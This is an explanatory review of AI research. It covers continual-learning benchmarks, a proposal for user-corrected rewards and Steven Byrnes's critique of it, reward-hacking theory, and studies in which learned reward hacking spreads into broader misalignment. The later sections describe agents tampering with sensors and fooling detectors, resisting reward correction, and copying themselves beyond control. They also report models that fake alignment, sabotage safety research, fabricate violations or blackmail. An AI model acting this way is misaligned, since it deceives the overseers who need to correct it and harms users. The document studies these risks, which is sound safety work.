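| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
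| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

All eleven agents improved. The four largest gains differ by no more than repeated runs of a single model typically do, so their order means little. Some agents were still improving when the test ended. In SynergyCorp, where the player has to work out what pleases each boss, Opus 5.5, Astra and several others reached their best score in the fifth and last round in all three runs.

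### What memory adds

In Learn2Play Bench, Li and colleagues compared a control agent that forgets each round before the next with an agent that receives the complete record of earlier rounds. They also compared the control with four methods that process the record: Reflexion, ReasoningBank, Agent Workflow Memory and EvoTest. EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a small helper program after each round.

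| Memory | Kimi K3, average | Kimi K3, gain | Opus 5, average | Opus 5, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete record | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Reflexion | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| EvoTest | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

The control didn't improve, which is good evidence that the other agents' gains came from experience. Its best rounds still scored much higher than its average, reaching 54.7 with Kimi K3, because several attempts give an agent several chances to be lucky, so the best round is a poor measure of learning. The gain can also understate learning. EvoTest raised Kimi K3's average by 16 points over the control with almost no measured gain, which could happen if the agent learned most of what it was going to learn after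 the first round.

Li and colleagues stress that keeping the complete record can work better than more elaborate methods. It did at least as well as all of them with Kimi K3, though it had no such lead with Opus 5. They suggest that the elaborate methods can do worse because a written lesson can turn a single failure into a rule. In GemForge, where players combine ingredients into gems, one EvoTest agent had tried only one combination of two finished gems, which failed. By the fifth round, its instructions ruled out every combination of the more valuable gems. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791 points. An agent with the complete record could have seen how little evidence supported the rule. Li and colleagues say this case doesn't prove that summarising caused the overall difference.

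Complete records are also expensive, at about $3.09 per round with Opus 5. The same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, cost $0.65 per round and did better. Claude Code raised Opus 5's average from 53.8 in OpenCode to 62.3 and its gain from 21.3 to 27.1. OpenAI's harness, Codex, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 41.1 to 54.8. Li and colleagues think models do better in their own companies' harnesses because the companies train the models in those harnesses and adapt the harnesses to the models.

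A flexible harness doesn't help every model. GPT-5 Mini averaged 22.3 in OpenCode, where it gained 9.2, and 30.5 as the control, where it didn't improve. As with agents A and B, the setup that learned more did worse throughout the test.

### Rules, answers and plans

Li and colleagues searched the notes and actions of nine of the models for evidence that they had learned each hidden rule. Models that learned more of the rules did not always score higher. Opus 5 worked out every GemForge recipe in at least one run, but its best rounds averaged only 32 percent of the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 73 percent, although it found only some of the recipes for the most valuable gems. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the search also covered rounds played after scoring had ended. In Dungeon, most agents found the treasure and the exit, but none mapped all 20 rooms.

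Some agents knew a rule but planned badly. In Haunted Inn, Opus 5 knew which guests it had to keep apart, but it gave each guest the first safe room and had no safe room left for the last guest. In the next round, it held rooms back for the guests who were hardest to place.

Ten of the games test transfer by changing the characters or the layout in every round while keeping the rules the same. Li and colleagues compared these games with versions that never change. Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per round in the unchanging versions, the fastest of the nine combinations of model and harness in this test, but by only 2.2 in the changing ones. Opus 5 slowed much less, from 4.1 to 3.5. In one round of SynergyCorp, Opus 5 used what it had learned about the objects on bosses' desks to predict what new bosses would like, and got the maximum of 137 points. Sonnet 5 seems to have remembered particular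 answers instead of learning a rule. It tested each new boss from the beginning and got 67.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best people still do better than the agents. The top student's score, averaged across the games, was 84.3, compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. But they used that same score to pick each game's top student from 21 to 30 players, while the agents' figures are averages of three runs. The average student's best round scored 43.6, and the average student did worse than ten of the eleven models on all three measures in the first table.

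The students varied their actions more from round to round than the agents did. After a bad round, they set a new personal best 33 percent of the time, against 22 percent for the agents. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the agents' figure includes the control, which has no information about how its previous round went.

### Five assignments in a row

Most jobs lack the exact scores and short rounds of games. For *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026), more than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks from their own work, in fields from accounting to chip design. Each task has five assignments, and the agent has to pass each one to reach the next.

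In one ladder, a company's chip contains an old version of an open-source processor. The agent first lists the fixes in newer versions and decides which matter for the chip. It then uses the list to explain why a counter gives wrong readings, adapts the fixes to the old design, and shows that the patched design is secure. Finally, it writes a notice for customers who have already bought chips. The agent's files and the emails and records in the exam's simulated office software stay available throughout the ladder.

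Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and harness. Each worked through the 120 ladders in the same order and could keep notes from one ladder to the next. In one run, an agent could submit each assignment only once. In a second run, an agent that failed learned which category of requirements it had missed and could revise its work once. These are some of the results, as percentages:

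| Model and harness | Assignments passed, one submission | Assignments passed, with revision | Ladders completed, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Hermes-Agent | 25.7 | 26.7 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hermes-Agent | 21.8 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
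| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenClaw | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

Feedback and revision raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This gain doesn't measure what agents learn from one assignment to the next, because a second submission helps even an agent that learns nothing, as repeated attempts do in pass@k. The feedback adds information about the current assignment, but the figure combines its effect with that of the extra attempt.

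The low completion rates are not clear evidence of poor learning either. With revision, the median combination passed the first assignment in 62.5 percent of ladders and all five in 8.3 percent. An agent with a constant 61 percent chance of passing each assignment would complete a similar 8.4 percent of ladders. The assignments also become more demanding, from an average of 19 requirements in the first to 37 in the fifth.

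Among agents that reached a given assignment, the median share that passed it rose from 55 percent at the second assignment on the ladder to 80 percent at the fifth. This rise could reflect learning, or it could reflect selection, because an agent reaches the fifth assignment mostly on ladders that suit it. Zhao and colleagues point out both possibilities and say that measuring the value of knowledge kept between ladders would require running the same agents with their memory reset before each ladder.

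The harness again mattered a great deal. Across the six models that Zhao and colleagues tested in both harnesses, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2 percent of assignments with revision, and OpenClaw passed 16.8 percent. The researchers can't tell how much of this difference comes from better memory and how much from better handling of files and tools.

### When an AI marks the exam

Another AI agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, marks the submissions. It opens the files, looks up records in the simulated software and checks each requirement on a list that the human author wrote. An assignment passes only if the marker accepts every item.

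Zhao and colleagues compared the marker's judgments with people's on 732 items from 60 submissions. They agreed on 96.86 percent and disagreed on about 23 items. Because one failed item fails the whole assignment, even a small error rate per item can cause many wrong results. If the marker wrongly rejected 3 percent of correct items, independently of each other, a flawless submission with 27 items, the average number, would pass only 44 percent of the time (0.97²⁷). If the marker's mistakes are mostly wrong acceptances, the published scores are too high instead. Agreement on single items doesn't establish how often the marker gets a whole assignment wrong.

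In three separate gradings of the same work, the marker gave the same verdict on 553 of 556 items. This consistency makes comparisons between agents fairer, but it also means that the marker will probably repeat a mistaken verdict if an agent resubmits its work. An agent that receives wrong feedback may change a correct part of its work, then write down the wrong lesson and carry it into later ladders.

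For marking to be reliable, every exam item must have one clear answer that the marker can verify. This makes it easier to test whether an agent cited the right edition of a specification than whether its email to a worried customer was tactful.

### ARC-AGI-3

The Learn2Play games tell the agent its goal, but ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts agents into unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goal. An agent has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people, so an agent that eventually wins by trying everything gets little credit.

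Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. The best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent around the benchmark's launch, according to ARC Prize's paper on it, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in ARC Prize's July results. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Astra turned what it observed into logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them.

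The two scores differ because the harnesses retain different information for the model. The Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it becomes long.

Suppose Astra has ruled out four explanations of how a door opens and believes a fifth, but its notes contain only the fifth. If the fifth is wrong, Astra may test the first four again under the Standard harness, using up actions and lowering its score. With the Provider Adapter, it still has the reasoning that ruled them out. The complete records in Learn2Play Bench have a similar advantage, since they let an agent go back to its evidence when a conclusion turns out to be wrong.

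The results support this explanation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens. The whole test cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

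OpenAI had made the same point about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations tripled its score. OpenAI has an interest in the higher numbers, but ARC Prize itself measured Astra's 99.9 percent.

The Standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter score is closer to what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's own tools. News reports often compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9 percent with Sol's Standard score of 7.8 percent. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement between two models from one company.

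*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a provider adapter by December. Tufa Labs won the benchmark's public competition with 72.56 percent, using an open-source system that runs offline. Competition entries must run within strict compute limits, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the large commercial models.

A model that scores close to 100 percent can learn an unfamiliar game quickly. But the test covers learning within one game, where the agent can use a lesson soon after learning it. It doesn't test whether the agent would retain the rules months later, after hundreds of other games.

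### Why the results seem to disagree

Differences in scoring explain much of why agents appear to learn almost perfectly in ARC-AGI-3 but hardly at all in the Continual Learning Exam. In ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench, an agent sees the results of its actions as it plays, and Learn2Play Bench also gives credit for partial success. In the exam, missing one requirement out of 27 fails the assignment and bars the agent from the rest of the ladder. Passing the exam also requires professional skills that a model may lack however well it learns from experience. Comparing different models adds to the contrast, because Astra did not take the exam. Claude Opus 5 took all three tests, and it passed 47.7 percent of the exam's assignments with revision but scored only 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

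A model's rank as a learner in one setting is weak evidence about how it will rank in another. Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain of the eleven models in Learn2Play Bench, but feedback and revision raised its exam result by only 1.0 percentage point in one harness and 1.7 in the other. Sonnet 5 was among the weaker models in the games but gained 13.2 points in the exam, more than any other combination of model and harness. The harnesses differed between the two benchmarks, which may explain part of this. Learning a game's rules over five or ten rounds is also a different skill from repairing a report after a hint about which category of requirements it missed.

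The three benchmarks barely test whether agents retain what they learn. The exam comes closest, because the fourth assignment in the chip ladder requires the repairs from the third to keep working, but no agent returns to an old ladder after doing fifty others. Two of the benchmarks keep weights fixed, so they also can't measure the forgetting that comes from changing weights.

The reset comparison that Zhao and colleagues describe would be much easier to run than a test lasting months. Their run of Opus 5 with revision took 59 hours of the agent's working time and cost $721. Repeating it with the agent's memory cleared before each ladder would probably cost about as much and would show whether the notes from earlier ladders helped.

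## Can a reward be corrected while the agent learns from it?

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent by fixed rules. An agent that helps someone get fit has no such score, so a person has to choose what to reward and may choose badly. Silver and Sutton propose letting users correct that choice while the agent learns. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this will stop working once agents are capable enough to interfere with the corrections.

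### One optimisation inside another

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a neural network computes the reward, a single number, from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. The network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Users also report how satisfied they are, and their feedback adjusts the network.

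This makes two optimisations, one nested in the other. If w stands for the network's adjustable settings and R(w) for the reward it computes with them, then:

- Inner level: find π(w), the policy with the highest expected return under R(w).
- Outer level: find the w whose policy π(w) gets the best feedback from users.

The inner level needs a lot of experience, which sensors can easily supply, while the outer level needs only occasional feedback. A small amount of human data can therefore direct a lot of learning.

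Silver and Sutton apply the idea to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the Earth. Under their scheme, people would show concern as the factories spread, and the outer level would change the reward before the Earth was used up. They compare this to the way people set each other goals and revise them when someone exploits them.

Silver described the same idea on the DeepMind podcast, as quoted in Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025). The system's overall goal would be to support human well-being, and it would change course when people showed distress. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

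According to a footnote in the essay, the user's feedback can also be seen as the agent's one real reward, and the network's output as a means of getting more of it. On that reading, the agent gains by influencing the feedback, whether or not doing so helps the user.

### The step tracker and the paint shaker

Byrnes imagines a fitness agent that takes the user's step tracker and attaches it to a paint shaker. Some invented numbers show how far correction could deal with this. Suppose steps and sleep each have a score from 0 to 1, and

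reward = w·steps + (1 − w)·sleep

Honest help scores 0.7 on both. Tampering scores 1.0 on steps and 0.7 on sleep, so its reward is 0.7 + 0.3w.

| Weight on steps (w) | Honest help | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The user notices that they are no fitter and complains, so the outer level lowers w from 0.5 to 0.2. Tampering still earns more reward, as it does at every positive w. Setting w to zero removes this advantage, but also removes the agent's reason to get the user walking. If the user instead judges by the step count on their phone, they will be pleased with the tampering, and their feedback may raise w.

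A further signal can change the result. Say a detector catches tampering with probability q, wrongly accuses honest help with probability f, and subtracts a penalty c each time it goes off. Honest help then wins if

c·(q − f) > 0.3w

With w = 0.5, c = 1, q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, honest help averages 0.60 and tampering averages 0.35. Silver and Sutton's network could learn to detect tampering from signals it already receives, because thousands of steps recorded at a resting heart rate are suspicious.

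Suppose the agent can also influence the detector. It pays a neighbour to wear the tracker on a run, which produces a convincing heart rate and lowers q to 0.12. Tampering now averages 0.73, again more than honest help. The penalty would have to exceed 7.5 to reverse this, and the average penalty from false alarms would then be larger than the 0.7 that honest help earns. If q falls as low as f, no penalty is large enough to make honest help score higher than tampering.

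### Is every available reward flawed?

Byrnes pictures the outer level as two buttons, "good" and "bad", that set the weights on a hundred measured signals. Adjusting the weights helps only if some setting leads to acceptable behaviour. He calls the range of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks no setting does.

Byrnes worries about more than false readings. An agent rewarded for steps the user really takes could force them to exercise and stop them from switching it off. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could spend that time gathering money to hire tutors or bribe the examiner. If signs of distress lowered the reward, as Silver suggests, the agent could gain by forcing or altering people so that they showed fewer. With examples like these, Byrnes challenges Silver and Sutton to write down a reward that he can't find a way to game.

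A theorem gives his claim partial support. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward with a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for it. They call the two hackable if there are policies A and B for which

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

where J is the expected return. Moving from A to B then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. They prove that if the available policies contain an open set, a proxy can be unhackable in only two cases: it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Containing an open set means, roughly, that somewhere among the policies the agent can shift its action probabilities slightly in any direction. This holds for the set of all policies, and also for all nearly optimal ones and all nearly deterministic ones.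 The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that doesn't depend on earlier history.

The easiest case to follow is an agent that can flip a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one. Varying the odds lets it match the return of any other policy. Suppose policy P matches a coin with a 60 percent chance of the best policy under the true reward, but one with only a 40 percent chance under the proxy. A coin with a 50 percent chance then beats P under the proxy and loses to it under the true reward. No such coin exists only if the two percentages agree for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies identically.

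Useful unhackable proxies exist when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth 1, but earns reward only for the attic and the bedroom. If it either cleans a room or doesn't, no change in which rooms it cleans raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room some of the time. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90 percent of the time gives a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Switching to always cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1.

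*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem about finite lists by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) must not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility result for errors in a world model, with no exception for finite lists. An agent that plans with a learned model, as Silver and Sutton's would, could therefore exploit the model's errors and go wrong even if its reward were right.

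Neural networks usually adjust their action probabilities continuously, so the open-set condition will normally hold. In that case, changing w can't produce an unhackable reward unless the new reward happens to rank every policy as the user does. But a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the harm and however unlikely the agent is to find it. The definition even covers good behaviour that the proxy undervalues, and Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that could solve climate change but is only learning to wash dishes. The theorem therefore supports the claim that almost every setting of w has a flaw, but not that every flaw is dangerous. It also compares fixed rewards, whereas the outer level might change w before the agent reaches a bad policy.

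Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the available policies or limiting how hard the agent optimises, and testing what it has learned before using it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a theoretical justification for one such limit, a penalty for departing from a trusted base policy. The penalty would also discourage the unfamiliar strategies that Silver and Sutton hope agents will discover.

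### Repairing a reward between rounds

Developers already correct rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward if they don't like the result, as Cursor did when Composer learned to make broken tool calls. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) described this practice and discussed an alternative in which the system treats the given reward as evidence about what its designers want and estimates when that reward is reliable.

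Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the usual cycle. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the flawed reward that a person wrote and learns a correction to add to it:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record some of its attempts, and some by a reference policy, which can be mediocre.
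3. Ask which attempt in each pair is better.
4. Adjust the correction to fit the answers, and start again.

The method assumes that a person is more likely to prefer an attempt with a higher total reward. In the tracker example, honest help earns 0.70 and tampering 0.85, so with the uncorrected reward the method predicts only a 46 percent chance that the user prefers honest help. If the user does prefer it, a correction of −1 for tampering raises the predicted chance to 70 percent. Raising the reward for honest help would fit the user's preference equally well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the reward for the worse attempt, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high. Where the original reward already agrees with the user's preference, the method tries not to change it.

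They tested the method in four simulations with a known flaw:

| Task | Flaw in the reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns when infections were low |
| Insulin for diabetes | Put the cost of treatment first | Sacrificed the patient's health |
| Motorway traffic | Counted average speed | Blocked a slip road so that other cars couldn't join |
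| Watering tomatoes | Counted tomatoes that looked watered | Went to a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered |

In all four tasks, the repaired reward led to a better policy than the reference policy. Within the number of comparisons that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues allowed, the method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a whole reward from preferences. After two corrections, it was well ahead in every task except traffic. These results are averages of three runs. When the researchers trained for longer on the finished rewards, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse, evidently because its repaired reward still had a flaw that appeared only with more training.

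Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy and the repaired reward is unhackable in Skalse's sense. The proof assumes that the preferences contain no errors, and the guarantee covers only the trained and reference policies.

The answers in step 3 came from the true reward, with some random error, because paying experts for so many comparisons would have cost too much. The sprinkler could therefore distort the original reward but not the judge's answers. If it had distorted both, the judge would have agreed with the flawed reward, and the method would not have detected the flaw. The experiment is good evidence that feedback can fix a bad reward when the agent can't affect the feedback. A harder test would let the agent change what the judge sees.

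### When the agent plans around the correction

Byrnes expects the usual cycle of training, watching and changing the reward to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail when agents can plan well enough to anticipate corrections and work around them. An agent whose goals differ from its developers' goals could behave well when watched and still copy itself to computers they don't control. Early warnings might appear, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but developers would probably correct those too, see the deception stop, and conclude that they had solved the problem.

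Even without deception, a correction takes time to change the agent's plans. As Byrnes explains, an agent that plans ahead judges plans by its value function, which it learned from past rewards. Suppose the fitness agent values tampering at 0.85 and honest help at 0.70 when the new detector reduces the average reward for tampering to 0.35. With a step size of 0.1, successive attempts lower its estimate for tampering to 0.80, 0.76, 0.71 and 0.68, so the agent tampers four more times before it switches to honest help. The delay does little harm with a step tracker, but an agent that escapes or rewrites its own reward needs to do so only once.

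The agent may also object to the correction itself. Byrnes compares such an agent to a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but the person foresees that it would change what they want, which is bad by their present values. An agent that values paperclips could object to a planned change to its reward for the same reason.

### What language models borrow from people

Today's language models seem mostly friendly, and they too were trained with reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks this is little evidence about how the agents that Silver and Sutton describe would behave, because the models' friendliness comes from imitating people. During pretraining, a model that reads polite replies learns to produce them. An agent that learns only from reward doesn't learn to copy what it observes in this way. If it watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads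 to ice cream, but it will queue only if it already wants some. It could likewise learn all about human kindness without becoming kind.

How far this applies depends on how much of an agent's behaviour comes from reward. Most current agents are first trained on human text. A commenter on one of Byrnes's later posts, *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), argued that this pretraining gives a model many possible ways to behave and that reinforcement learning then selects among them. If so, the reward could bring out either the kindness or the deceit in human text, depending on how good the reward is.

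### Sutton's reply and the commenters' objections

Sutton replied to the essay on X by April 25, and Byrnes answered him there. In general, Sutton thinks people worry too much about AI. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked whether the threat is a property of AIs, which "don't even exist yet", or something people project onto them. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he told a conference in September 2025 that "fear of AI is exaggerated" and that some people who stoke it benefit from it. These remarks don't address the two-level reward. Byrnes points out that Sutton is willing to predict future agents' abilities from their algorithms, and thinks Sutton should examine their motives the same way.

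One of the more detailed objections in the comments under Byrnes's essay is that developers will have to solve reward hacking to make agents powerful at all. AlphaZero became superhuman in games whose score it couldn't cheat. An AI that does research is not much use if it learns to write convincing papers with false results. The commenter therefore expected progress to stall until someone found a general remedy, which would also make agents safer.

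Byrnes replied that a simple reward button could make an agent useful without any such remedy. For example, the owner tells the agent to earn a billion dollars, and presses the button only after the money is in the bank and the lawyers have checked it. This works until the agent can seize the button. The commenter thought it would be a very hopeful sign if an agent spent a year earning the money honestly when it could already have seized the button. Byrnes agreed, but said he was talking about an agent that wants the button and can't yet get it.

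Byrnes and the commenter also disagreed about using such agents for safety research. The commenter thinks checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one, so people could reliably reward good research. Byrnes thinks the agent would learn to produce whatever convinces its judges, and notes that experts on AI safety have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound.

Another commenter accepted that patches to the reward will eventually fail, but thought the timing mattered most. If they fail early, companies will have to invest in better methods. If they fail very late, AI systems may already have helped to solve the problem. The dangerous case is in between, when agents can automate AI research but can't yet do reliable safety research. Someone replied that they doubted companies would learn from early failures.

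### Rewards that look inside the agent

In his December 2025 posts, Byrnes considers what a better reward might look like. He writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the reward can respond only to detected lies. The tampering detector has the same weakness.

Byrnes traces the difficulty to what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on an agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. In the companion post, *Reward Function Design*, he argues that nearly all rewards in current research are behaviourist, and that they would teach Silver and Sutton's agents to misbehave when nobody can see. He thinks human social instincts work differently. People feel pride or guilt when they merely imagine how others would see them, so their brains must produce some rewards from what they are thinking.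 A comparable reward for an AI would have to depend on the agent's internal activity, and Byrnes doesn't yet know how to build one.

The companion post also considers freezing part of the agent's value function before it fits every error in the reward. The fitness agent might learn to value a healthy user and stop updating that value before it discovered the paint shaker. But freezing too early may leave the agent with a wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent's goal of going right. Byrnes thinks a simple cut-off date would be too crude and hasn't found a rule for choosing which values to freeze and when.

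The same post repeats an older sketch of his, in which the agent would rate each plan both on how many paperclips it produces and on how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". The word "remain" is essential because if the goal were only for people to end up in control, the agent could take over now, make its paperclips, and hand back power much later.

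## What agents learn when the reward is flawed

Byrnes's fitness agent is imaginary, but real models also learn to cheat for reward, as Composer did with broken tool calls until Cursor changed the reward. Changing the reward is enough if the model has learned only one trick, but may not be if the same training has made it more likely to cheat on other tasks or to deceive people about matters unrelated to code.

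Models that learn some ways of cheating can become more likely to cheat in other ways. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. The researchers trained models on some of the exploits and tested them on others. After training, models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used the unfamiliar exploits more often, whether or not anyone asked them to. Models from the Qwen family did so only when explicitly asked to hack. The training seems to have made both families better at exploiting checkers, but only the GPT-OSS models more inclined to do it without being asked.

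### Anthropic's experiment and its replications

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much wider effect in "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL". They used trial-and-error training to produce emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on something narrow. Researchers had earlier seen it in models trained to imitate insecure code, which went on to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

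*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a post, summarises an experiment in which researchers trained a model in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real products. The researchers helped the model discover the hacks. In one version they first trained it on synthetic documents, which are invented texts that resemble ordinary training data, and in another they put hints in the prompt. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that, with one set of documents, they had to limit descriptions of reward hacking to 1 percent of the mixture to keep the model from misbehaving before any trial and error.

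Once the model had learned to hack its reward, it also pretended to share its trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, adding safety training on varied situations, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. Jose and Stastny report that the third was the most reliable.

Their own experiment, at the safety research group Redwood Research, shows the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download. They took 103 programming problems and altered the tests to require wrong answers, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending its program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers. The prompt included hints about both hacks. GRPO reinforced the attempts that passed, and after 24 training steps the models that had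 found the hacks used them almost every time.

Jose and Stastny then tested the models outside programming. In one test, the model is a trading assistant that will get a larger role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate a violation. In another, the model can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. An automated auditor added eight further measures, such as whether the model deceived users unprompted. Jose and Stastny averaged all ten into one score, where higher is worse.

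The misalignment score rose as models learned to hack, but not in training runs where the model never found the hacks. Across five runs, models that had learned to hack ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that hacked just as much, but under a prompt which said that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", scored about the same as models that never hacked. Models trained after the researchers repaired the environment were also less misaligned, so programming practice alone is unlikely to have caused the increase.

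The set-up is still artificial because only cheating earned reward, and the prompt explained how to cheat. In ordinary training, some honest attempts also succeed and earn reward. Other AI models judged the results.

The effect has also been hard to reproduce elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, used the open models Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS. The models consistently learned to hack, but misbehaved at low rates on every test except the one about framing a colleague. Average misalignment was highest when the prompt asked the model to hack, the opposite of Anthropic's result. In the comments under the study's post, one reader doubted that this difference meant much, and another commenter agreed that little could be concluded from such low rates and wide error bars.

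OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also points to a weaker effect, which its main test of misalignment did not detect. Two models trained to reward hack scored 0 percent on that test. The researchers suspected subtler problems, so they tested the models for deception and found what they describe as "some misaligned behaviors". One of the models, a version of GPT-4o, also showed more activity in an internal feature that they associate with a toxic persona.

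It seems safe to say that learned cheating can spread, and that how far depends on the model and the training. We can't tell from these experiments how often this happens in commercial models, because the researchers designed them to produce hacking.

### Giving the model permission

Researchers call the permission remedy "inoculation prompting". Developers add to the training prompt a sentence that allows or requests the bad behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model. There are two explanations for why permission to cheat can make a model behave better.

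One explanation is that human writing associates cheating with dishonest people. Rewarding a forbidden hack in training strengthens whatever made the model act like a rule-breaker, which also affects how it treats a colleague. An engineer whose employer asks her to find holes in a test is not being dishonest when she finds one. Similarly, if the prompt makes the hack part of the job, rewarding it need not strengthen other dishonest behavior.

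The other explanation, from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is that the model learns to connect the hack with the unusual prompt, so removing the prompt removes the trigger. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found this pattern in two small Qwen models. They exploited a loophole almost every time when the training prompt included a sentence pointing to it, and almost never after the researchers removed that sentence.

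If the second explanation is right, the behaviour is still in the model and anyone who types the sentence may bring it back. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on several kinds of bad behaviour. In one test, they trained a Qwen model to imitate programs that only handled the known test cases. They also tried replacing the English sentence with a specially trained token, an artificial word that they deleted from the finished model so that no user could type it. The table gives the percentage of new problems on which the model hard-coded its answers:

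| Training | Without the sentence | With the sentence or a close variant |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 96.3 | 96.1 |
| English sentence | 4.9 | 75.6 |
| Deleted token | 4.4 | 29.7 |

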